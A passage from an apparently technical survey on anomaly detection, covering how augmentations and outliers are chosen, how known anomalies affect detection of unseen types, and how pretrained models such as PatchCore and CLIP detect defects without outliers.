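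Yoo and colleagues argue that trying several augmentations and reporting the one with the best test score creates an illusion of progress in published results. One-class benchmarks are supposed to provide no information about the test anomalies during training, but this selection uses their labels, even though the network never sees them.

They make the same criticism of outlier exposure, because researchers took the outliers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests from the larger collections that contain those benchmarks. A factory has no such collection of images resembling its future defects.

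The criticism doesn't apply equally to every choice of augmentation. An engineer who expects scratches and cracks can reasonably choose CutPaste without looking at any test labels, and Yoo and colleagues accept that augmentations can express this kind of expertise. CutPaste's results on MVTec AD also barely depended on its settings, so careful tuning can't explain them. But choosing local patches is still a guess that defects are local. A high AUC on MVTec AD is evidence that the guess suits the defects in that dataset, but much weaker evidence that it would suit a factory where parts tend to arrive upside down.

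Research on graphs has the same problem. In *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection*, Li, Wang and van Leeuwen found that detection depends heavily on the training task, its settings and the weights given to different tasks. They report that most methods make these choices either arbitrarily or with the help of labels, and warn that using labels leads to severe overestimates of performance.

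### Choosing without labels

The obvious remedy is to choose the augmentation without using labelled anomalies. Li, Wang and van Leeuwen proposed an internal evaluation strategy, which compares settings without such labels, and tested it with ten graph detectors.

*Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data* (2023) describes another approach, which is to choose the detector that scores best on a validation set of real normal images and synthetic anomalies. The anomalies come either from a diffusion model guided by normal images or from local alterations. Lau and colleagues also validate on synthetic anomalies. But scores on synthetic anomalies need to put the candidate detectors in the same order as scores on real ones would, and a validation set of pasted patches will probably favour a detector trained on pasted patches.

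Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2023), in *End-to-End Augmentation Hyperparameter Tuning for Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, look for information about real anomalies in unlabelled data. Their method, ST-SSAD, needs a batch of new images that contains both normal samples and anomalies, but nobody has to say which are which. It alternates between two steps:

1. Train the detector to separate normal images from synthetic anomalies made with the current settings, such as the size of a covered rectangle or the angle of a rotation.
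2. Adjust those settings so that the normal images and synthetic anomalies together resemble the unlabelled batch more closely in feature space.

The normal images in both collections come from the same distribution, so most of the remaining difference should come from the gap between synthetic and real anomalies. Reducing the difference should therefore make the synthetic anomalies more like the real ones. For the second step, the loss is

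½ Σ ( ‖z − μ_normal‖ + ‖z − μ_synthetic‖ )

where z is the feature vector of an image in the unlabelled batch, the sum runs over the batch, and the two μ are the average features of the normal training images and the synthetic anomalies. The method first rescales all the features to keep their total spread constant. Otherwise the network could reduce the loss by shrinking every feature towards zero.

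ST-SSAD uses differentiable augmentations, so a small change in a setting changes the image smoothly. The method can therefore tune the settings by following the slope of the loss, instead of training a separate detector for every combination. On 41 tasks covering semantic anomalies and defects, ST-SSAD did significantly better than methods whose settings researchers had chosen by hand without labels. It also learned different settings for different anomalies when the normal data were the same.

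ST-SSAD works without labels, but the unlabeled data must contain real anomalies. For the screw factory, a week of unsorted photographs from the belt might be enough to tune the size of synthetic scratches. But if no screw that week had a half-cut thread, the photographs would not show how to imitate that defect.

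## Do known anomalies help or hurt with kinds never seen?

A factory that has kept a few hundred scratched screws can train its detector on them instead of on imitation scratches. This should help the detector find more scratches, but the effect on its ability to find half-cut threads is harder to predict. In some experiments, training on labelled examples of one type of anomaly made a detector much better at catching certain other types and much worse at catching the rest.

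### A dangerous reading that looks healthy

Lau and colleagues use blood pressure to illustrate how known anomalies can mislead a classifier. To put numbers on the example, suppose that healthy readings follow a bell curve with a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 10. The hospital's only known anomalies are patients with high blood pressure, whose readings have a mean of 160 and the same standard deviation. A classifier trained on these two groups learns the ratio of their densities, which in this case is

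h1(x) / h2(x) = e^(56 − 0.4x)

The ratio equals 1 at a reading of 140, halfway between the two means, and it keeps rising as the pressure falls. At 120, it is about 3,000. At 80, it is e²⁴, or about 26 billion, so the classifier gives this patient far higher odds of being healthy than a patient with an average healthy reading. But 80 is dangerously low, four standard deviations below the healthy mean, and hardly any healthy patient would have it.

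The classifier is right on the task it was given. A reading of 80 is very rare among healthy patients but far rarer among patients with high blood pressure, so "healthy" is the correct choice between the two groups. More training data from either group would not change this.

In the worst case of the three-cluster model by Mirzaei and colleagues, the unknown anomalies are on the opposite side of the normal data from the known ones. If the unknown anomalies are patients whose readings have a mean of 80 and the same standard deviation, the AUC for detecting them is 0.2%.

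### Mixing known anomalies with uniform ones

A detector that ignores the known anomalies and assumes a uniform reference distribution would flag the reading of 80, but it would waste what the hospital knows about high blood pressure. Lau and colleagues combine the two by treating the density of anomalies as a mixture:

h2(x) = s · h_known(x) + (1 − s) · h_uniform(x)

Here h_known is the density of the known anomalies, h_uniform is constant over the whole input space, and s is a number between 0 and 1. Setting s = 0 gives the assumption behind one-class training, and s = 1 gives ordinary two-class classification. In practice, the classifier learns to separate normal samples from a combined set of known anomalies and randomly generated points.

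For the blood pressure example, let the uniform distribution run from 60 to 200 and set s to one half. The ratio h1/h2 then depends on the choice of h2 as follows:

| Reading | Known anomalies only | Uniform only | Half known, half uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 26 billion | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 8.9 million | 0.76 | 1.5 |
| 120 | 3,000 | 5.6 | 11 |
| 140 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 160 | 0.0003 | 0.002 | 0.0006 |

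With the mixture, the patient at 80 is clearly anomalous. A detector that accepts every reading with a ratio of at least 1 accepts readings from about 98 to 139.5 and flags the rest. It catches 98.0% of patients with high blood pressure, the known anomaly, and 96% of those with low blood pressure, the unknown one. It wrongly flags 4.0% of healthy patients.

This protection lowers the detection rate for high blood pressure, because some of the false alarms now come from healthy people with slightly low readings. At the same false-alarm rate, the classifier trained on known anomalies alone would catch 98.8% of the patients with high blood pressure instead of 98.0%. The loss is small here, but its size depends on s and on how much the known anomalies overlap with the normal data.

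### Why the mixture is easier to learn

Lau and colleagues also argue that a classifier without synthetic anomalies may have to learn a function with a sudden jump, even when the densities of normal data and known anomalies are both smooth. Suppose that inputs lie between 0 and 1. The density of normal data falls steadily from 4 at x = 0 to zero at x = 0.5 and stays there. The density of known anomalies is zero up to x = 0.5 and then rises steadily to 4 at x = 1. Neither density jumps, but the probability that an input is normal drops abruptly from 1 to 0 at x = 0.5.

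The output of a standard neural network changes continuously with its input. If the target function jumps from 1 to 0, the network must therefore be wrong by at least one half somewhere near the jump, however large it is. Making the output very steep there can confine large errors to a narrow strip, but can't eliminate them.

Adding uniform anomalies smooths out the jump. If half the anomalies in this example are uniform, they contribute 0.5 to the anomaly density at every input, and the probability that an input is normal falls gradually, from 0.62 at x = 0.4 to 0.14 at x = 0.49 and 0 at x = 0.5. Lau and colleagues prove that with uniform anomalies in the mixture, smooth densities always give a smooth target.

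The uniform part also makes the answer "anomaly" wherever there are no training samples of either group. Without it, the ratio in those places is zero divided by zero, and the training data do not constrain the network's answer.

The smoother target allowed Lau and colleagues to prove a convergence theorem for neural networks. As the training data grow, the network's error approaches the lowest error possible for the mixture. Apart from logarithmic factors, the gap shrinks at the rate

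n^(−α(q+1) / (d + α(q+2)))

where n is the amount of training data, d is the number of input dimensions, α measures how smooth the target is, and q is larger when fewer inputs fall close to the boundary. Steinwart and colleagues had shown that a support vector machine trained against uniform noise eventually finds the right region, whereas this theorem gives a speed, applies to neural networks and allows for known anomalies.

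The gap shrinks much more slowly as d grows. With α = 1 and q = 1, the exponent is −2/(d + 3). Halving the gap takes four times as much data for a single measurement such as blood pressure, about 180 times as much for the 12 network measurements that Steinwart and colleagues used, and about 10⁴⁶³ times as much for the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image. The theorem is therefore informative for tables with few columns but of little use for raw images.

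The guarantee also requires the number of known anomalies to grow with the rest of the data, because no method can learn their distribution from a small, fixed set. It applies only to the average error over the mixture, which can be very low even if the detector misses every unknown anomaly. This can happen when the unknown anomalies are concentrated in one small region that the uniform part barely covers.

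### Network attacks and harmful text

Lau and colleagues tested the method on several kinds of data, including network traffic, photographs of manufactured objects and harmful text. They trained each detector on normal data and known types of anomaly, and then tested it on types missing from training. Adding uniform synthetic anomalies to a plain classifier improved detection on 19 of the 24 unknown types. If synthetic anomalies were as likely to hurt as to help, a result at least this good would have a probability of about 0.3%. (That calculation treats the 24 types as independent, and types from the same dataset are not.)

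The network traffic came from NSL-KDD, a standard dataset with four categories of attack. A denial-of-service attack floods a server with requests so that it cannot serve genuine users. Probing means scanning a network for weaknesses. In a remote-access attack, an outsider gains access to a machine, and in privilege escalation, an ordinary user gains administrator privileges.

Only one of these types was known during training. The paper's text identifies it as remote access, but its tables list privilege escalation. Lau and colleagues say they chose the type with the fewest training examples, which supports the tables. *A Review of Various Datasets for Machine Learning Algorithm-Based Intrusion Detection System* (2025) counts 52 records of privilege escalation in the full training file and 995 of remote access.

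Without synthetic anomalies, the plain classifier had an AUPR of 34.5% on denial-of-service attacks. The standard test file contains 7,458 such attacks and 9,711 normal records. If the test used all of them, random scores would give an AUPR of about 43%, so the classifier would be worse than guessing. It would have tended to rate attacks as more normal than ordinary traffic, the same error as in the blood pressure example. Synthetic anomalies raised the AUPR to 79.3%.

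On privilege escalation itself, the AUPR fell from 60.9% to 48.6%, although the paper's text describes an improvement. Both figures are far above chance, which is about 2%, the share of this type in a test set where all other records are normal. But the loss is much larger than in the blood pressure example. With so few real examples in training, the random points may have greatly reduced their influence on the classifier.

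Deep SAD has a training term that pulls normal data towards a centre. Without synthetic anomalies, it scored 89.9% on denial-of-service attacks, more than ten points above the improved classifier. Adding synthetic anomalies lowered its score to 84.2%. So the plain classifier gained from them because nothing else in its training made it treat points far from the normal data as anomalous. Deep SAD's centre term already did this.

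Some detectors of harmful text scored nearly perfectly on the validation data but poorly on unknown types of harmful text. Validation data can only include known types of anomaly, so choosing the detector with the highest validation score may favour the one that fits those types most narrowly.

### One known class and eight unknown ones

Ruff and colleagues ran an early systematic test of this problem on Deep SAD. They used the standard one-vs-rest tests on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but gave the detector labelled anomalies from only one of the nine anomaly classes. They then tested it on all nine, eight of which were new to it. With cats as the normal class, for example, the known anomalies might be trucks, and the test would also include ships, birds and frogs.

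The result could depend on which anomaly class was known, so they repeated the experiment with each of the nine. With ten choices of normal class, this gave 90 experiments for each amount of labelled data. They compared Deep SAD with one-class detectors, an ordinary classifier, and an older kernel method that also uses labelled anomalies. They deliberately gave the kernel methods an unfair advantage by tuning their settings on a tenth of the test data.

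Even a few labelled anomalies from one class improved Deep SAD's average results across all nine anomaly classes. The benefit was clearest on CIFAR-10, the most varied of the three datasets tested.

An ordinary classifier has a natural handicap in this test. Suppose it separates the known class perfectly and does no better than chance on the other eight. Its average AUC is then

(100% + 8 × 50%) / 9 ≈ 56%

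Each additional known class adds five to six points, so the classifier reaches 100% once all nine are known. Ruff and colleagues therefore expected the ordinary classifier to catch up at some point when they increased the number of known classes in another series of experiments. A test in which most anomaly types are known would make this classifier look as good as a method designed for new types.

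"Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection" explains Deep SAD's advantage in terms of entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. If the network's outputs for normal data follow a bell curve with the same variance in every direction, their entropy rises with the logarithm of that variance. Pulling normal samples towards the centre lowers the variance and therefore the entropy. Penalising the network for placing anomalies near the centre raises their entropy by scattering them widely. This suits anomalies because they need not resemble one another.

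This explains why known anomalies need not limit the detector to their own type, but it does not show that they never do. The network only has to scatter the anomalies it trains on. How it handles an unseen class depends on which features it used to separate the known anomalies from the normal data. An average over nine anomaly classes can also rise while the results for some of them fall sharply.

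### Which unseen types gain and which lose

Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, looked at each class separately. In one of their experiments, the normal data were 6,000 pictures of tops from Fashion-MNIST, and the known anomalies were 600 pictures from one other class. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of normal test images, and then measured recall, the share of anomalies it caught, on every other class. The table gives averages over 100 runs:

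| Anomaly class | Deep SVDD (no known anomalies) | Deep SAD, shirts known | Deep SAD, sneakers known | Deep SAD, both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirts | 9% | 71% | 11% | 69% |
| Pullovers | 13% | 90% | 13% | 90% |
| Coats | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
| Dresses | 17% | 24% | 16% | 23% |
| Bags | 49% | 38% | 80% | 63% |
| Trousers | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Boots | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |
| Sandals | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
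| Sneakers | 55% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

Training on shirts as known anomalies made the detector excellent at finding pullovers and coats, two types it had never seen. It also made the detector miss most boots, although a detector trained without known anomalies caught 92% of them. Gains and losses across the eight unseen classes nearly cancelled out, so average recall rose only from 38% to 40%.

Training on sneakers was much safer. Recall rose sharply on sandals and bags, and it fell by no more than about one percentage point on any class. Average recall over the unseen classes rose from 32% to 45%.

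Ye and colleagues relate the difference to how closely the known anomalies resemble the normal data. In pixel distance, shirts are very close to tops, while sneakers are far from them. Separating shirts from tops required a large change in how the network scored images, which affected other classes unevenly. The network already placed many sneakers away from the tops, so learning to reject the rest had little effect on other classes.

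Ye and colleagues expected detection to improve for unseen classes that resemble the known anomalies and to worsen for those that don't. The results in the table mostly fit this, but pixel distance is a crude measure of resemblance. Dresses and bags are equally far from shirts in pixel distance, yet dresses gained seven points and bags lost eleven. The network may have learned something more specific, such as long sleeves, which most pullovers and coats have and boots and trousers lack. Ye and colleagues did not test this explanation.

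The finding complicates the common advice to train on outliers that lie close to the normal data. Such outliers can tighten the boundary on one side, but if they all lie on that side, the detector may perform worse elsewhere. Similarly, Liznerski and colleagues found that the worst single outliers to train on often had colours like those of the normal images.

Training on both known types removed most of the damage. With shirts and sneakers in equal shares, recall on boots returned to 95%, and average recall over the seven remaining unseen classes rose from 35% without known anomalies to 66% with them. The exception was trousers, which look like neither shirts nor sneakers. The detector caught only 5% of them, even fewer than after training on shirts alone.

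### The same pattern in other detectors and data

Other methods have the same problem as Deep SAD. HSC, trained on the same shirts, caught 27% of boots and 6% of trousers. Ye and colleagues also tried autoencoders, which flag an image when they reconstruct it badly. An autoencoder trained to reconstruct shirts badly caught 7% of trousers, while an ordinary one caught 59%. The drop was smaller for boots, from 98% with the ordinary autoencoder to 90% with the one trained on shirts. A one-class term in the loss evidently does not guarantee protection, though it helped Deep SAD with denial-of-service attacks.

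The most worrying result for security comes from a dataset of mobile-phone radio spectrum measurements, which contains normal use and four kinds of attack. Two are narrowband, affecting a small range of frequencies, and two are wideband. Deep SVDD caught 99% of both wideband attacks and almost none of the narrowband ones. After training on one narrowband attack, Deep SAD caught 99% of that attack and 93% of the other narrowband attack, but only 50% of one wideband attack and 38% of the other.

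An operator hit by a narrowband attack might well retrain the detector on it. The retrained detector would catch the next attack of that kind but miss at least half of the wideband attacks that the old one would have caught. Training on a wideband attack did no such harm, but it didn't help with narrowband attacks either. Deep SAD still caught at most 6% of them.

Results on satellite images were more mixed. When very damp grey soil was the normal class, adding damp grey soil as a known anomaly raised recall on red soil from 67% to 92%. It lowered recall on soil with vegetation stubble from 40% to 19%, and on cotton crops from 96% to 80%.

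One way to avoid the losses is to keep the old one-class detector running beside the new one and flag an input when either of them does. On each class, the pair catches at least as many anomalies as the better detector alone. In the experiment with shirts, the pair would catch at least 92% of boots, 90% of pullovers, and an average of at least 58% over the unseen classes. The false-alarm rate would be between 5% and 10%, depending on how often the two detectors flag the same normal images. Whether the extra detections justify the extra false alarms depends on how much trouble a false alarm causes, and a single detector would also catch more if it were allowed a 10% false-alarm rate.

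### Can anyone measure the bias in advance?

Ye and colleagues call the change in recall relative scoring bias. It is the recall of the new detector minus that of a baseline, with both thresholds set to the same false-alarm rate. For boots, it is 29% − 92%, or −63 points. They proved how many labelled validation samples are enough to estimate it. To get within ε of the true value with a given confidence, the number grows in proportion to

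1 / (a²ε²)

where a is the share of anomalies in the validation set. Halving the permitted error takes four times as many samples. If anomalies make up 1% of the validation set instead of 20%, it takes about 400 times as many.

The theorem assumes that the validation anomalies are a fair sample of those the detector will encounter. With such a sample, the operator of the mobile network could have seen in advance that recall on wideband attacks would drop, but there would then be no unknown types. The theorem is more useful for checking that a new detector has not become worse on known types, for instance by testing the detector retrained on narrowband attacks against recordings of old wideband ones.

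For types of anomaly not seen in training, the only evidence is indirect. *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) uses counterfactual explanations, which are versions of an anomaly altered so that the detector classifies them as normal. If the detector has learned what makes an image anomalous, the altered version should also look normal to a person.

In one experiment with images of coloured digits, researchers trained a classifier using only blue anomalies. The repaired versions of a blue zero looked roughly normal, but those of a cyan five and a yellow eight, whose colours were missing from the training anomalies, did not. The researchers conclude that the classifier had learned to treat blue itself as the anomaly. A classifier trained with outlier exposure, which used more varied outliers, didn't show this bias.

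A person can inspect such pictures and notice that a detector relies on colour, or perhaps sleeves. But someone still has to supply an example of the anomaly for which the detector needs repair, so the method works best for types of anomaly that people can imagine but have not collected.

### Few labels and few types

Many papers report large improvements from a small number of labelled anomalies. Their experiments usually measure something different from what Ye and colleagues measured, so the findings do not necessarily conflict.

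*ADBench* (2022), a large comparison of anomaly detectors, varies the share of training anomalies that are labelled and leaves all other training data unlabelled. When only 1% of the anomalies were labelled, most detectors that used the labels did better than the best detector that did not.

Suppose a bank's training data contain 10,000 fraudulent payments of many types. Labelling a random 1% of them gives the detector 100 examples. Any type that makes up a few percent of all fraud will probably appear among the 100, so the detector has seen nearly every common type it will meet. The benchmark shows that a detector can work with few labels, but those labels are drawn from all types, which is quite different from having many labels from one type. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment, the detector had 600 labelled shirts, which gave it no information about boots.

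A bank's labelled fraud cases are rarely a random sample either. They are the ones that customers reported or investigators found, so they will overrepresent the types that are easy to notice. The bank's situation is somewhere between ADBench and the experiment with shirts.

### Testing on unseen types only

Research on open-set supervised anomaly detection deals with this problem directly. The detector trains on normal data and a few labelled anomalies, and it must find both the types it has seen and the types it has not. *Catching Both Gray and Black Swans* (2022) set out two ways to test such detectors, each with either one or ten labelled anomalies:

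- In the general setting, the labelled anomalies come at random from all the types in the test set. Some types may be missing from training, but nobody controls which.
- In the hard setting, they all come from a single type, and the researchers remove every example of that type from the test. All the remaining anomalies are of unseen types.

The general setting resembles practice, where people often don't know how many types their examples cover, but it can be an easy test of generalisation. Suppose a product has five equally common types of defect. With ten random examples, the chance that a given type is missing is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so on average only about half a type is missing from training. With one example, four of the five are missing. A result with ten examples in the general setting therefore mostly measures how well the detector finds known types, and the hard setting is needed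 to answer the question about half-cut threads.

Removing the known type from the test also avoids a flaw in the Deep SAD experiments, where the known class remained among the nine anomaly classes and raised the average a little. Even in the hard setting, results should be reported separately for each unseen type. Ye and colleagues' detector trained on shirts would have passed a test on pullovers and coats but failed one on boots, and an average would have hidden both results.

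*Anomaly Heterogeneity Learning for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2023) criticises earlier methods for treating all known anomalies as samples from one distribution, when unseen anomalies can come from any distribution. It uses the few known anomalies to simulate many different anomaly distributions and trains a single model on artificial tasks in which some anomalies are unseen. Across nine datasets, this substantially improved several existing detectors on both seen and unseen types, and the gains extended to unseen anomalies in new domains. Like Lau and colleagues' method, it adds invented anomalies to known ones, but it bases them on the known anomalies instead of using uniform noise that covers the whole space.

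*Open-Set Supervised 3D Anomaly Detection* (2026) studies the problem in three-dimensional scans of industrial products. As in the hard setting, the test contains only normal samples and defects from categories missing from training, but the known defects may come from several categories instead of one. The researchers train each detector with two different numbers of labelled defects from the known categories, so their results can show whether more examples of known defects, such as scratches, improve detection of unseen ones.

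## Do pretrained models remove the need for outliers?

A detector trained from scratch has to learn both what images contain and what makes them normal, often from a few thousand normal images or fewer. Auxiliary outliers help partly because they add variety to this small training set. A network pretrained on a large general dataset already has features for wheels, fur and wood grain, so a detector built on it might do just as well without outliers.

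### Comparing an image with stored normal images

The simplest approach uses the pretrained network unchanged. In *PANDA*, Reiss, Cohen and colleagues (2020) took a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, ran the normal training images through it, and stored the features from just before its last layer. The anomaly score of a new image is the average distance from its features to the k nearest stored features. They call this baseline DN2, short for "Deep Nearest Neighbors".

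On CIFAR-10, DN2 reached a mean AUC of 92.5%, compared with 90.1% for the 2019 detector that predicts rotations and translations. The gap was much wider when normal images were scarce. With about ten training photographs of each flower species, DN2 reached 94.1% and the 2019 detector 65.9%. With about 59 training images per class of white blood cell, the figures were 87.4% and 57.7%. Blood cells look very different from ImageNet photographs, so the pretrained features are useful even for images unlike those used in pretraining.

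DN2 scored lower on MVTec AD, at 86.5%. It represents each photograph as a single feature vector, which a scratch on a screw may barely change.

### PatchCore

Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, compared small areas instead of whole images. Their method, PatchCore, works as follows:

1. Run each normal image through a network pretrained on ImageNet, and take the features from its middle layers, where each position describes a small area of the image.
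2. Average the features at each position with those of its immediate neighbours, so that small shifts matter less.
3. Store the results from all the normal images in a memory bank, and thin it out by repeatedly keeping the feature vector furthest from those already kept.
4. For each area of a new image, find the distance to the nearest stored feature vector. The image's score is the largest of these distances, adjusted upwards if the nearest stored vector is itself unusual.

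The largest distance reveals small defects that an average would hide. At the resolution Roth and colleagues used, a photograph yields 28 × 28 = 784 areas. Suppose the distance is 1 for an ordinary area and 4 for each of five scratched ones. The scratches raise the average from 1 to only 1.02, but they raise the maximum to 4.

The 320 training photographs of screws give about 250,000 feature vectors, and keeping 1% leaves about 2,500. A random 1% might contain hundreds of near-identical vectors from the background and few from screw tips. Keeping the most distant vectors preserves rare but normal details, which would otherwise cause false alarms.

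PatchCore reached a mean AUC of 99.1% on MVTec AD with 25% of the memory bank and 99.0% with 1%. Combining three networks at a higher resolution raised this to 99.6%. With the best threshold for each category, it misclassified 42 of the 1,725 test images, although finding those thresholds requires the test labels.

PatchCore uses no outliers or synthetic anomalies, but its design still includes a guess about which layers of the pretrained network will reveal anomalies. Roth and colleagues avoided the last layers because these are specialised for classifying objects and have lost fine detail. For videos of pedestrians, where the anomalies include fighting and cycling, they switched to deeper layers because the scenes are closer to ImageNet photographs. The layers and neighbourhood size they chose were also the ones that worked best on the MVTec AD test images. Yoo and colleagues' criticism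 of tuning augmentations on test labels therefore applies here too, although PatchCore's results barely change with the size of its memory bank.

### Fine-tuning without collapse

PANDA also adapts the pretrained network to the normal data, using the Deep SVDD loss. Deep SVDD removes the network's bias terms to prevent collapse, but this rules out most ready-made networks, so Reiss and colleagues kept the bias terms.

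Their network can therefore collapse, but this takes time, and detection improves before it happens. Suppose that normal images start at an average squared distance of 1 from the centre and an anomaly at 2. After some training the distances might be 0.2 and 0.8, so the anomaly is now four times as far away as a normal image instead of twice. After much more training both might be 0.01, and the difference is gone. Reiss and colleagues observed this pattern and tried three ways to keep the early gain:

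- They stopped after a fixed amount of training, such as 15 passes through the CIFAR-10 images.
- They saved copies of the network during training, computed the ratio of a new image's distance to the average training distance in each copy, and used the highest ratio as the score.
- They added a penalty for changing weights that were important in pretraining.

The last option minimises

Σ ‖ψ(x) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

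where ψ(x) is the feature vector of a normal image x and c is the centre. In the second sum, θᵢ is a weight of the network, θᵢ* is its value after pretraining, and Fᵢ measures how strongly that weight affects the original ImageNet task. Weights with a small Fᵢ can move freely, while those with a large one stay near their old values.

With this penalty and a nearest-neighbour score, the mean AUC on CIFAR-10 rose from 92.5% to 96.2%. Stopping fine-tuning after a fixed time worked equally well on CIFAR-10, but on photographs of cats and dogs it reached only 91.9%, compared with 97.3% with the penalty and 96.0% without fine-tuning.

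Reiss and colleagues also tested how much the original Deep SVDD gains from its one-class training. They replaced that training with whitening, a linear rescaling of the autoencoder's features, and scored 64.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 64.8% for the original. One-class training therefore added almost nothing to the autoencoder's features.

Pretraining does not help every detector. Starting the transformation-predicting detector from pretrained weights lowered its AUC on CIFAR-10 from 90.1% to 86.6%. This method relies on the network doing its task badly on anomalies. Pretrained features raised the network's accuracy at predicting the rotation of anomalous images from 52% to 61%, while its accuracy on normal images fell slightly. A network trained only on deer might use the antlers to tell which way up an image is, which fails on horses, whereas a more general network can use the position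 of the sky.

### Adding outliers to a pretrained network

Reiss and colleagues then trained the pretrained network as an ordinary classifier of normal images against random web images. The mean AUCs show where the outliers helped:

| Normal data | Stored features, no fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on normal images | Fine-tuned with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.5% | 96.2% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (20 broad groups) | 94.1% | 94.1% | 97.3% |
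| DIOR (aerial photographs) | 93.0% | 94.3% | 95.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.5% | 95.6% | 91.8% |
| Cats and dogs | 96.0% | 97.3% | 94.5% |

On Fashion-MNIST and on cats and dogs, training with outliers did worse than storing the features without training. Reiss and colleagues point out that all the clothing pictures are grey, so a network can separate them from web photographs by colour alone. For cats and dogs, a plausible reason is that the outliers mostly differ from cats in ways that dogs do not. Good starting features evidently do not stop a network from learning a shortcut during fine-tuning.

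### Detecting anomalies with two captions

Liznerski and colleagues went further and used no training images, either normal or anomalous. Their detector relies on CLIP, which its developers had trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, trained together to give similar outputs for an image and its own caption and different outputs for mismatched pairs.

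To detect anomalies among cats, the detector compares each image with the captions "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of something". If a is the cosine similarity to the first caption and b the similarity to the second, the anomaly score is

s(x) = exp(100b) / [exp(100a) + exp(100b)]

Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.28 to the cat caption and 0.24 to the other caption. The score is 1/(1 + e⁴), or about 0.02. If the similarities were 0.21 and 0.23, the score would be 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88.

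This score is closely related to the density ratio h1/h2. CLIP's loss has the same form as the contrastive loss in CSI, with captions in place of altered copies. In theory, with large batches, the loss is lowest when the scaled similarity equals the logarithm of

p(image | caption) / p(image)

plus a constant. Subtracting the values for the two captions cancels p(image) and leaves log(h1/h2), where h1 is the density of images captioned as cats and h2 that of images captioned "a photo of something". The score is then h2/(h1 + h2), which is what a binary classifier learns from equal numbers of cats and outliers. CLIP only approximates this, and few real captions read "a photo of something". Still, the second caption has the role that random web images have in outlier exposure, so the method replaces the outliers with a description of them.

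Liznerski and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP with normal images and outliers, using the same score and the binary cross-entropy loss. The table compares the mean AUCs with those of BCE trained from scratch on the same kinds of outlier:

| Normal data | CLIP, captions only | CLIP, fine-tuned with outliers | BCE from scratch, with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.5% | 99.6% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet-30 | 99.88% | 99.90% | 97.7% |
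| CUB (birds) | 97.1% | 97.5% | 84.1% |
| DTD (textures) | 90.2% | 94.6% | 73.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.0% | 94.7% | 86.4% |
| MNIST | 59.0% | 96.0% | 98.4% |

On ordinary photographs, a pretrained model given two captions did better than models trained with thousands of outliers but no pretraining. Fine-tuning then added little on ImageNet-30 and birds. On CIFAR-10, it raised AUC by 1.1 points, which cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 1.5% to 0.4%.

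The captions gave an AUC barely above chance on handwritten digits. Scanned digits are probably rare among captioned web images, and "a photo of" describes them poorly. Fine-tuning raised the AUC by 37 points, but the small network trained from scratch with outliers did better.

Some of these gains come from the normal images used in fine-tuning, which were CLIP's first, rather than from the outliers. On Fashion-MNIST, DN2 reached 94.5% with normal images alone, almost the same as CLIP with normal images and outliers, although DN2 used a different pretrained network. PANDA's results on CIFAR-10 are a fairer test because the versions with and without outliers both train on the normal images. Adding outliers raised its score from 96.2% to 98.9%, which suggests that they can add information that neither pretraining nor normal data provides, as long as they resemble the anomalies.

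### Overlap with the pretraining data

Liznerski and colleagues raise an objection to their own experiment. If the pretraining data include trucks, then a truck among cats is new to the detector only in the sense that nobody labelled it as an anomaly. A high AUC might then be spurious and fail to carry over to other data. They reply that CLIP's developers found an insignificant drop in performance, on average, after removing data that overlapped with the test sets.

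The reply answers only part of the objection. It is good evidence that CLIP's results do not depend on having memorised the test images, but removing copies of those images still leaves an enormous number of other truck photographs, many with the word "truck" in the caption. The check also measured classification, where the goal is to recognise familiar classes. Liznerski and colleagues still call the reliance on pretrained models a somewhat problematic trend and ask for further research.

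The overlap is easier to see for DN2 and PANDA. ImageNet's labels cover many kinds of animals and vehicles, so pretraining taught the network to distinguish the sorts of object that appear as anomalies in CIFAR-10. Liznerski and colleagues left both methods out of the ImageNet-30 comparison because they could not make it fair.

Overlap between the pretraining data and the test anomalies matters if a benchmark is supposed to measure how well a detector finds unforeseen kinds of anomaly, because the people who labelled or captioned the pretraining images had already named most of the test anomalies. The overlap isn't a problem for someone who only wants to find trucks among cat pictures.

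PatchCore's result on MVTec AD is better evidence of generalisation. Its network was pretrained on ImageNet, which dates from 2009, so it cannot have trained on the test images in MVTec AD, which dates from 2019. The network's features also responded to cracks and stains, even though ImageNet's labels cover only objects. This argument is weaker for newer models pretrained on web images, which may include published benchmarks.

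### What the features must already represent

Detectors that rely on frozen pretrained features assume that new anomalies differ from normal data along directions the pretrained model already represents. Let φ(x) be the features of a good screw and φ(x′) those of the same screw with a defect. The detector can find the defect only if φ(x′) − φ(x) is large compared with the usual differences between the features of good screws. Roth and colleagues name the transferability of the pretrained features as PatchCore's main limitation.

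Pretrained features capture cracks because object recognition needs features for edges and textures. They may not capture that a screw is one millimetre too short, since identifying a screw rarely depends on its exact length. If the features omit length, storing more photographs of good screws cannot restore it. Fine-tuning on screws of the wrong length could, provided someone anticipates the defect and includes examples of it. This is one remaining use for synthetic anomalies and carefully chosen outliers.

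Using captions in place of normal images can also cause false alarms. Stropeni and colleagues warn that detectors that rely on a vision-language model's general knowledge may flag patterns that are common in the dataset. If every acceptable product has the same discolouration, such a detector may still flag it as a defect, while one that stores normal samples would accept it.

### Defect benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

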